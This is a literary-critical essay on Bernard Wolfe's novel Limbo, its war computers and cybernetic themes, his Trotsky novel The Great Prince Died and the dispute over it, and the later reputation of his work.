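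Helder's followers soon got bored with lying still. Most of them accepted atomic-powered artificial limbs, which made them stronger and faster. The rival East Union did the same. The two powers compete in a peaceful Olympics and for columbium, a rare metal needed to make the limbs. In 1990 the East Union's athletes win every event. They then show off their latest invention, arms that end in guns, and open fire on the Inland Strip's officials. Helder hits back at once with weapons he has been hoarding.

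Hayles points out that Wolfe had become bolder about the engineering. Parks could only give Kujack a leg with push-buttons, but the limbs in *Limbo* connect to the wearer's nervous system. Such an arm is harder to give up than a rifle, because the man's society, his job and his own nerves have adapted to it.

Bukatman (1991), in *Postcards from the Posthuman Solar System*, thinks Immob's believers have surrendered to the machine they say they have mastered. A speech by one of their lecturers is good evidence for this. The lecturer admires EMSIAC as pure brain, with no arms or legs to distract it, and boasts that the human brain has begun "to overhaul itself in the image of the robot". Bukatman is less convincing when he derives Wolfe's imagery from Georges Bataille, a French writer on sacrifice and self-mutilation, because he offers no evidence that Wolfe had read Bataille.

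### The machine as an alibi

Martine explains the war in his notebook. He writes that people say a mechanical brain has "robbed" them of their decisions, and Helder overlooks the inverted commas around "robbed". Martine thinks EMSIAC "had to be invented" so that man "could go on feeling sorry for himself". Ryder calls the machine the perfect alibi. Human beings designed it, and soldiers chose to carry out what it printed, but afterwards everyone could blame the computer. Martine comes to see everyone he has known, himself included, as "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains" that the big EMSIAC had merely put together.

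In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had similarly warned that people who throw their responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back to them. He also thought that an organisation that uses people as cogs is itself a machine. Wiener feared that people would hand over decisions through carelessness or a lust for power. Wolfe proposed a different motive, which was that they wanted to be able to say they had had no choice.

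Critics give different accounts of how the war started, which affects how good the alibi is. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that computers triggered it, and Ryder says that the EMSIACs led the world into it. Bukatman says in a note that the two supercomputers had been moving towards merging into one global unit, and that desperate human beings set them against each other. In Bukatman's account the alibi is false, because people started the war.

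Wolfe's thesis combines two claims. The first is that people who obey like machines afterwards blame the machine, and the second is that they built it because they unconsciously wished to suffer and feel wronged. A reader can reject Bergler and still accept the first claim, since the ordinary wish to avoid guilt is enough to explain the blame. But Wolfe weakens even that claim by writing about "man" in general. A pilot who obeys EMSIAC can refuse, though he may die as a result, whereas the people he bombs have no choice and their complaint against the steamroller is true.

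Ryder finds a different fault, in the way the war ends. When one EMSIAC goes out of action the other stops too, because its designers built it "to play a two-handed game, not solitaire". Ryder objects that war is not chess and that the surviving machine should have won. He also asks why neither machine foresaw its own destruction. He suggests that Wolfe may have meant the flaw as part of the satire, with the computers behaving as if they shared their makers' wish to suffer. A simpler explanation is that Wolfe took the generals' comparison of war to chess literally. A chess program whose opponent leaves the room has not won and just waits for the next move. The result is absurd because the comparison was bad. The halt also suits Wolfe's thesis, since the surviving side could have gone on fighting if anyone there had still been used to making decisions.

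Ryder then reverses the alibi in *Limbo*, where a machine takes the blame for human beings, and applies it to military drones. He argues that armed forces that keep a human operator "in the loop" are using that person to take the blame for a machine. The computers do most of the work, and there is little to judge operators by except hours logged and targets killed, so everything encourages them to say yes. They are useful as an alibi because they could still say no. The argument about incentives is plausible, but Ryder gives no testimony from operators and no figures on how often they refuse.

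Ryder's other modern case fits less well. Alexander Blackman, a British marine, shot a wounded Taliban fighter in 2011, and a court convicted him of murder, later replaced by manslaughter. Ryder uses the case to argue that armies want soldiers to act like robots and then punish them for it. But the laws of war forbid killing a wounded prisoner, so the court punished Blackman for breaking rules that marines are trained to follow. Ryder ends by wondering whether humans make decisions at all. If they don't, nobody in *Limbo* is hiding their decisions behind EMSIAC, and Martine's desertion isn't the real choice that Wolfe needs it to be.

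### Wiener's influence and the women of "Limbo"

Hayles thinks Wolfe followed Wiener closely, sometimes down to the phrasing. Wiener explained tremors, and even schizophrenia, as faults in feedback, and most of his examples involve movement. Wolfe's Immob likewise treats war as a disorder of movement that surgery can cure.

Martine performed lobotomies on aggressive patients on his island and learned that cutting out their aggression also removed their sexual feeling and creativity. He concludes that people are hyphenated creatures, creative-destructive and peaceful-aggressive, who must live with both halves. Hayles replies that a hyphen joins two things without changing them, whereas a cybernetic circuit changes whatever it connects. She believes that this frightened Wolfe, as it had frightened Wiener, and that he held on to the hyphen to keep human beings separate from their machines. Her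 account of Wolfe's fears is speculative, but his plot supports her point about circuits, since the men of Immob change once they put on their new limbs.

She also calls the novel "frustratingly misogynistic", and she has plenty of evidence. Women are not allowed to join the amputees. Martine describes nearly every woman he sleeps with as frigid and never wonders whether the fault is his. When Neen, an artist from the East Union, takes the active part in sex, Martine rapes her, and Wolfe has her enjoy it. The scene draws on Bergler's opinions about which orgasms are normal for women.

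The plot also involves an alibi in the ordinary sense. When they were students, Helder gave a fiery speech at a peace rally and afterwards raped a nurse called Rosemary, who killed herself. Martine reluctantly covered for him. Martine fully recalls this only when the new war breaks out, and he uses it to get in to see Helder. Wolfe evidently wanted readers to connect this private excuse with the public one. Yet Hayles shows that the narrator traces male violence to women, first to the mother who frustrates her baby and then to the woman who supposedly invites rape. Drawing on Bergler, Wolfe lets men blame their mothers and victims for their violence, even though he rejects a similar excuse from soldiers who blame a computer.

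## The later novels, the quarrel with science and the reputation of "Limbo", 1953–1985

The first science-fiction critics to review *Limbo* had little patience with it. In February 1953 Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, called it a "pretentious hodgepodge". They found the central idea interesting as a symbol but thought Wolfe had never worked out the details consistently or convincingly. P. Schuyler Miller, the reviewer for *Astounding Science Fiction*, was kinder in January 1954. He thought it a "colossus of a novel" but complained of its "endless talk".

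Both reviews applied the standards of the science-fiction magazines, whose readers expected a believable invented world and a story that kept moving. A literary reviewer in 1953 cared less about whether the limbs were plausible and read *Limbo* as a nightmare about aggression and guilt, "a gigantic castration fantasy".

Wolfe never wrote another science-fiction novel. *The Late Risers* (1954) follows hustlers, actors and drug dealers through New York at night. *In Deep* (1957) is a spy thriller in which Communists and ex-Communists pursue decades-old vendettas in Cuba. Wolfe also wrote television plays in 1955 and 1956. "The Ghost Writer" is about a political speechwriter who despises his work. Wolfe had himself spent years writing for other people. "Five Who Shook the Mighty" dramatised the trial of five Romanians who had seized their country's Communist legation in Switzerland. The Romanian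 embassy protested, and the Crusade for Freedom, an American anti-Communist campaign, gave the play a special award. "The Assassin", broadcast in February 1955, drew on Trotsky's murder, and four years later Wolfe wrote a long novel on the same subject.

### "The Great Prince Died"

*The Great Prince Died* (1959) takes place in a fortified house near Mexico City, where Victor Rostov, an exiled founder of the Soviet Union, is writing a life of Stalin. He is stuck on the chapter about the Kronstadt revolt. He argues about the revolt every day with his head guard, Paul Teleki, and with David Justin, a young American linguist who became a guard through somebody's mistake, much as Wolfe had. Justin searches for quotations to prove that the sailors were counter-revolutionaries, but everything he finds counts against Rostov. On the day of the murder, Teleki corners Rostov beside a rabbit pen, reads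 Justin's notes aloud and resigns. The assassin then arrives with a manuscript for Rostov to read, and Rostov is still thinking about Kronstadt when he dies.

Wolfe explained in his author's notes that he believed Trotsky's part in suppressing the revolt had tormented him and weakened his will to live, so that he ended as "a trapped and haunted man opening wide his arms to death". In the novel a Mexican official, Ortega, regards even the sandbags around the house as a provocation and says that Rostov did not have to wage a total struggle with Stalin. This is very close to Bergler's idea that the masochist provokes someone into hurting him, with Stalin as the person Rostov provokes. But unlike the men in *Limbo*, who could blame a computer for what they had done, Rostov cannot argue his way out of the blame.

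According to Hansen, who surveyed the reviews before attacking the book, Scribner's mailed the notes to some 2,500 "molders of opinion" before publication. Several critics then read the novel as history. William Henry Chamberlin told readers of the *Chicago Sunday Tribune* that it was largely true. Maurice Dolbier of the *New York Herald Tribune*, in an extract on the University of Chicago Press page for *The Great Prince Died*, praised fiction so convincing that readers might forget "that history may have happened in some other way". Raymond Rosenthal, presumably the man who had ghostwritten two of Wolfe's popular science books, admired the novel's power in the *New Leader*.

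Others questioned the book's characters. Bertram D. Wolfe, a historian of Russian communism and no relation to the author, recommended the book as history but thought that the author's disillusionment and his psychoanalysis kept the characters from coming alive. Orville Prescott of the *New York Times* asked whether such "pangs of guilt and remorse" were true to Trotsky. The novelist Dawn Powell complained in the *New York Post* that Bernard Wolfe had made the book impossible to judge, because it wasn't fact but he kept citing documents to anyone who tried to read it as fiction.

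### The household and the quotation

Hansen answered Wolfe in the summer of 1959, as a Trotskyist and a former member of the household. He remembered Trotsky being busy building the Fourth International, following the civil war in Spain and working on a life of Lenin. Kronstadt "came up in no prominent way at all". Hansen could recall only one significant occasion, on a trip to Pátzcuaro, when some schoolteachers paid Trotsky a friendly visit and one of them asked about it. He objected that Wolfe gave no one in Rostov's house the opinion that everyone in Trotsky's house had held.

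This is good evidence about what people said to one another, and it makes the daily quarrels in the novel very hard to believe. Wolfe partly conceded the point in his notes, writing that the inner agitation, "if it was there", had not shown itself as nakedly as he suggested. Hansen's evidence is weaker on what Trotsky felt. Hansen also played down how much the subject occupied Trotsky, who published two articles on it in 1938, the second partly at Hansen's urging.

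Those articles show no obvious remorse. *A new look at 1959 novel about Trotsky* (Auciello, 2015), a hostile review from the Trotskyist left, quotes the second article, in which Trotsky accepted "full and complete responsibility" and added that anyone who rejected such excesses had to reject revolution itself. In his unfinished biography of Stalin, Trotsky called the suppression a "tragic necessity". Auciello also gives a more mundane explanation for the chapter that Rostov can't write, which is that the real biography deals with Kronstadt briefly because Stalin had no important part in it.

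None of this disproves the theory, because a man can privately regret a decision he defends in print. But Wolfe was making the claim, so he needed some evidence of the regret. Hansen pointed out that the same method would work on Abraham Lincoln, whose side put down the New York draft riots in 1863. A novelist could give Lincoln a guilty conscience about the rioters and conclude that he had welcomed his assassination.

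Wolfe did offer one piece of evidence inside the story, a passage Justin discovers in an old memoir by "V.R.". Rostov mentions a political error and the blunders of some "less polished representatives", and asks whether the revolution should have killed itself as a punishment. Justin calls this a confession that slipped out. Hansen traced the passage to "Hue and Cry over Kronstadt", Trotsky's article of April 1938. Trotsky wrote there that Lenin had openly admitted in 1921 that the party had clung too long to its harsh wartime economic policy, then asked, "should the proletarian revolution really have committed suicide to punish itself?" Wolfe had added the clause about the blundering representatives and moved the sentence from a polemic into a memoir.

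Justin argues that Rostov gave himself away in his own words. A novelist may invent quotations for an invented character, but readers could learn something about Trotsky from this argument only if Trotsky had given himself away too. Even without the added clause, Trotsky's sentence can't be read that way. He was asking a rhetorical question to which his answer was no, and he used the word "suicide" for what the government had refused to do. Hansen slightly overstated his case when he said that the sentence referred to Lenin and not to Trotsky, because the error was the party's and Trotsky was defending a decision he had shared in.

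Hansen also compared the book to the Moscow Trials, because Wolfe had made up evidence and drawn a confession from his prisoner. The comparison was cruel, since Wolfe had spent part of 1937 helping to expose those trials. It was also unfair, because Wolfe, unlike Stalin's prosecutors, admitted that he had invented material. He wrote in his notes that "this work cannot be called history" and described his claim about Trotsky's guilt as an "informed guess". He also corrected one of his largest inventions. In the novel, Rostov leads the attack on Kronstadt himself, but Wolfe explained in the notes that Trotsky had drawn up the ultimatums with Lenin and taken no personal part in the fighting.

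But Wolfe wanted people to believe the guess about the real Trotsky, and calling the book fiction doesn't support it. Some of his changes to events also made the guess look better than it was. He moved the murder back a year to 1939, apparently to bring in Stalin's pact with Hitler, and left out the earlier machine-gun attack on the house led by the painter David Alfaro Siqueiros. Trotsky's behavior after that attack might have helped show whether he was tired of living.

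Dunayevskaya objected more mildly that Wolfe had attributed his own views to Trotsky. She had broken with Trotsky over whether the Soviet Union was still a workers' state, so she was not defending a leader, and she admired the rebel spirit she believed Wolfe had kept all his life. Her explanation is also simpler than Hansen's. Hansen had psychoanalyzed Wolfe, as Wolfe had Trotsky, and found in the novel an unconscious urge to take part in the murder, a reading no better supported than Wolfe's diagnosis of Trotsky.

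### A sympathetic portrait?

Readers without a stake in Trotsky's party often came away thinking better of him. The Los Angeles Times called Rostov "sympathetic", and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the novel as "a very positive treatment of Trotsky". Hansen, however, saw a caricature. A Trotskyist would take remorse over Kronstadt as a slur, because it implied that the government had been wrong to act, but most other people would see it as a sign of conscience. The novelist William T. Vollmann discusses Trotsky in *The Trotsky Paradox*, which The New York Review of Books published and which he adapted from his afterword to a new edition in 2015. He quotes the historian Robert Conquest's opinion that Trotsky had no sympathy for the regime's non-Communist victims, which, if correct, means that Wolfe gave Trotsky more of a conscience than he had.

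Vollmann thought the novel was neither accurate nor great literature. He defended it as a deliberately simplified parable about ends and means. In his view, the parable required Wolfe to make the sailors heroic victims, so Wolfe left out their killing of officers in 1917. For Vollmann, if Trotsky was right to kill for the revolution at Kronstadt, Stalin's agents could justify killing him on the same principle. If his murder was wrong, he was also wrong at Kronstadt, and had supported the kind of act that killed him.

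Vollmann admits that the paradox fails in the real world. One can think it right to storm a fortress full of armed rebels and wrong to murder an exile at his desk. The parable is more convincing about what happened after the fortress fell. Vollmann gives figures of 2,103 death sentences and 6,459 imprisonments. By then the sailors had lost their cannon and battleships, so Trotsky's argument that only force could deal with men who held the forts does not cover shooting them as prisoners.

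### California

A partial dramatisation of the novel on a television book programme in 1959 helped bring Wolfe to California. From 1960 *Playboy* published his stories and paid him a retainer for the first option on them. He also revised scripts for the film studios. Two of his own screenplays, one about *Playboy*'s founder, Hugh Hefner, and one adapted from Henry Miller's *Tropic of Cancer*, were never filmed. *The Magic of Their Singing* (1961) is about a university graduate among the Beats of New York, and the Los Angeles Times said it disparaged nonconformity. *Come On Out, Daddy* (1963) grew out of bitter magazine stories about Gordon Rengs, a novelist who goes to Hollywood for the money. Rengs returns in *Logan's Gone* (1974), among campus protesters and Vietnam veterans.

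The friend who sent Dunayevskaya a memorial of Wolfe said that he took no part in politics in these decades. He still wrote about it, and in September 1966 he looked back in the *New York Times* at Stalin's purges of thirty years earlier. He taught writing at UCLA, where he lectured in 1969 on the proletarian novel, a kind of book he had once thought a Marxist ought to write but had not wanted to write himself. By the 1970s he was working on a long novel of that kind, or close to it, about the California grape pickers' strike that began at Delano in 1965, but he never published it.

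*Memoirs of a Not Altogether Shy Pornographer*, whose title plays on Kenneth Patchen's novel *Memoirs of a Shy Pornographer*, came out in 1972. Two years later Wolfe signed a seven-book contract with Wollstonecraft, a new Los Angeles publisher that soon ran into financial trouble. According to Auciello, the contract led to *Trotsky Dead* (1975), a slightly rewritten version of *The Great Prince Died*. *Lies*, a novel about an undercover government agent who loses faith in his work, probably came out the same year. Trade journals advertised a biography of the actor John Garfield between 1975 and 1977, and the Los Angeles Times lists it among Wolfe's books, but it may never have gone to press. Wolfe published no more books after these.

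### The afterword of 1972

Wolfe's last contributions to science fiction were two stories for *Again, Dangerous Visions* (1972), a large anthology of experimental work. Its editor, Harlan Ellison, admired Wolfe and persuaded him to contribute. "The Bisquit Position" is an angry story about the Vietnam War, centred on a napalmed dog. In "The Girl with Rapid Eye Movements", a man and a young woman take part in a sleep experiment at a college, and their dreams grow more alike until the two are telepathic. Reviewing the anthology in 1973, Miller thought Wolfe's stories were probably the best writing in it, though he counted only the second as science fiction.

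In an afterword to the stories, Wolfe attacked both science and science fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his hostility "extreme" and reports that he considered science fiction the handmaiden of science. The war in "The Bisquit Position" may partly explain this hostility, since napalm was developed in a laboratory.

Twenty years earlier, in *Limbo*, Wolfe had drawn gratefully on Wiener and blamed people who wanted a machine to decide for them. By 1972 he was attacking science itself, or at least what he thought it had become. This is hard to reconcile with *Limbo*, in which the guilty blame the machine. Martine would have noticed that someone who holds science responsible for napalm may be letting off the officials who ordered it and the pilots who dropped it.

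His low opinion of science fiction was probably older. Miller reported, only as a rumour, that Wolfe had written *Limbo* as a parody of the genre, but the Encyclopedia also describes the novel as a "corrosive assault" on the premises of science fiction. In 1952 Wolfe seems to have been grateful to Wiener while still finding the science fiction magazines ridiculous.

### How "Limbo" found its readers

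Wolfe had a heart attack at home and died two days later, on 27 October 1985, at the Motion Picture and Television Hospital in Los Angeles. He was seventy. The Los Angeles Times headline mentioned pornography first and Trotsky second, and the Associated Press called him a "comic writer and aide to Trotsky". The Times called *The Great Prince Died* possibly his best-known novel. Dunayevskaya thought so too, and her notice does not mention *Limbo*. The Times described *Limbo* in one sentence as an early postwar novel against war and armaments, and did not mention computers or cybernetics.

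*Limbo*'s standing within science fiction had been rising for some time. In the same column of 1973, Miller, who had once grumbled about its endless talk, described it as "an unintended dark-horse classic". Carolyn Geduld had published a critical study of Wolfe the year before. His most influential admirer was the British novelist J. G. Ballard. HiLobrow's *Best 1952 Adventures (10)* (2017) quotes Ballard calling *Limbo* "one of the books that encouraged me to write SF", and the Encyclopedia adds that he more than once hailed it as the greatest American science-fiction novel. Ballard belonged to the New Wave, the writers of the 1960s who cared more about the mind than about rockets. Boucher and McComas had complained that Wolfe had a symbol and no convincing details, but a reader with Ballard's interests would hardly have minded.

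David Pringle included *Limbo* in *Science Fiction: The 100 Best Novels*, published the year Wolfe died. Laz quotes him calling it "the most ambitious work of science fiction" ever to come out of America, and one of the most successful. Critics later also saw cyberpunk, the 1980s fiction about computers and altered bodies, as a descendant of the novel. Hayles published a chapter on *Limbo* in 1999.

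Publishers kept bringing out new editions of *Limbo*. A British edition, *Limbo '90*, appeared in 1953, and Penguin issued a cut version in 1961 with a jacket that advertised cybernetics taken "to its logical conclusion". Ace published an American paperback in 1963, Carroll & Graf another in 1987 and Westholme a third in 2010. The book joined the SF Masterworks series in 2016. That year, SF Gateway's *Masterworks Spotlight* introduced it with Ellison's praise of Wolfe as one of the most original writers of the century, but also called it a "forgotten classic". Laz had remarked in 2012 that most science-fiction fans had probably never heard of it.
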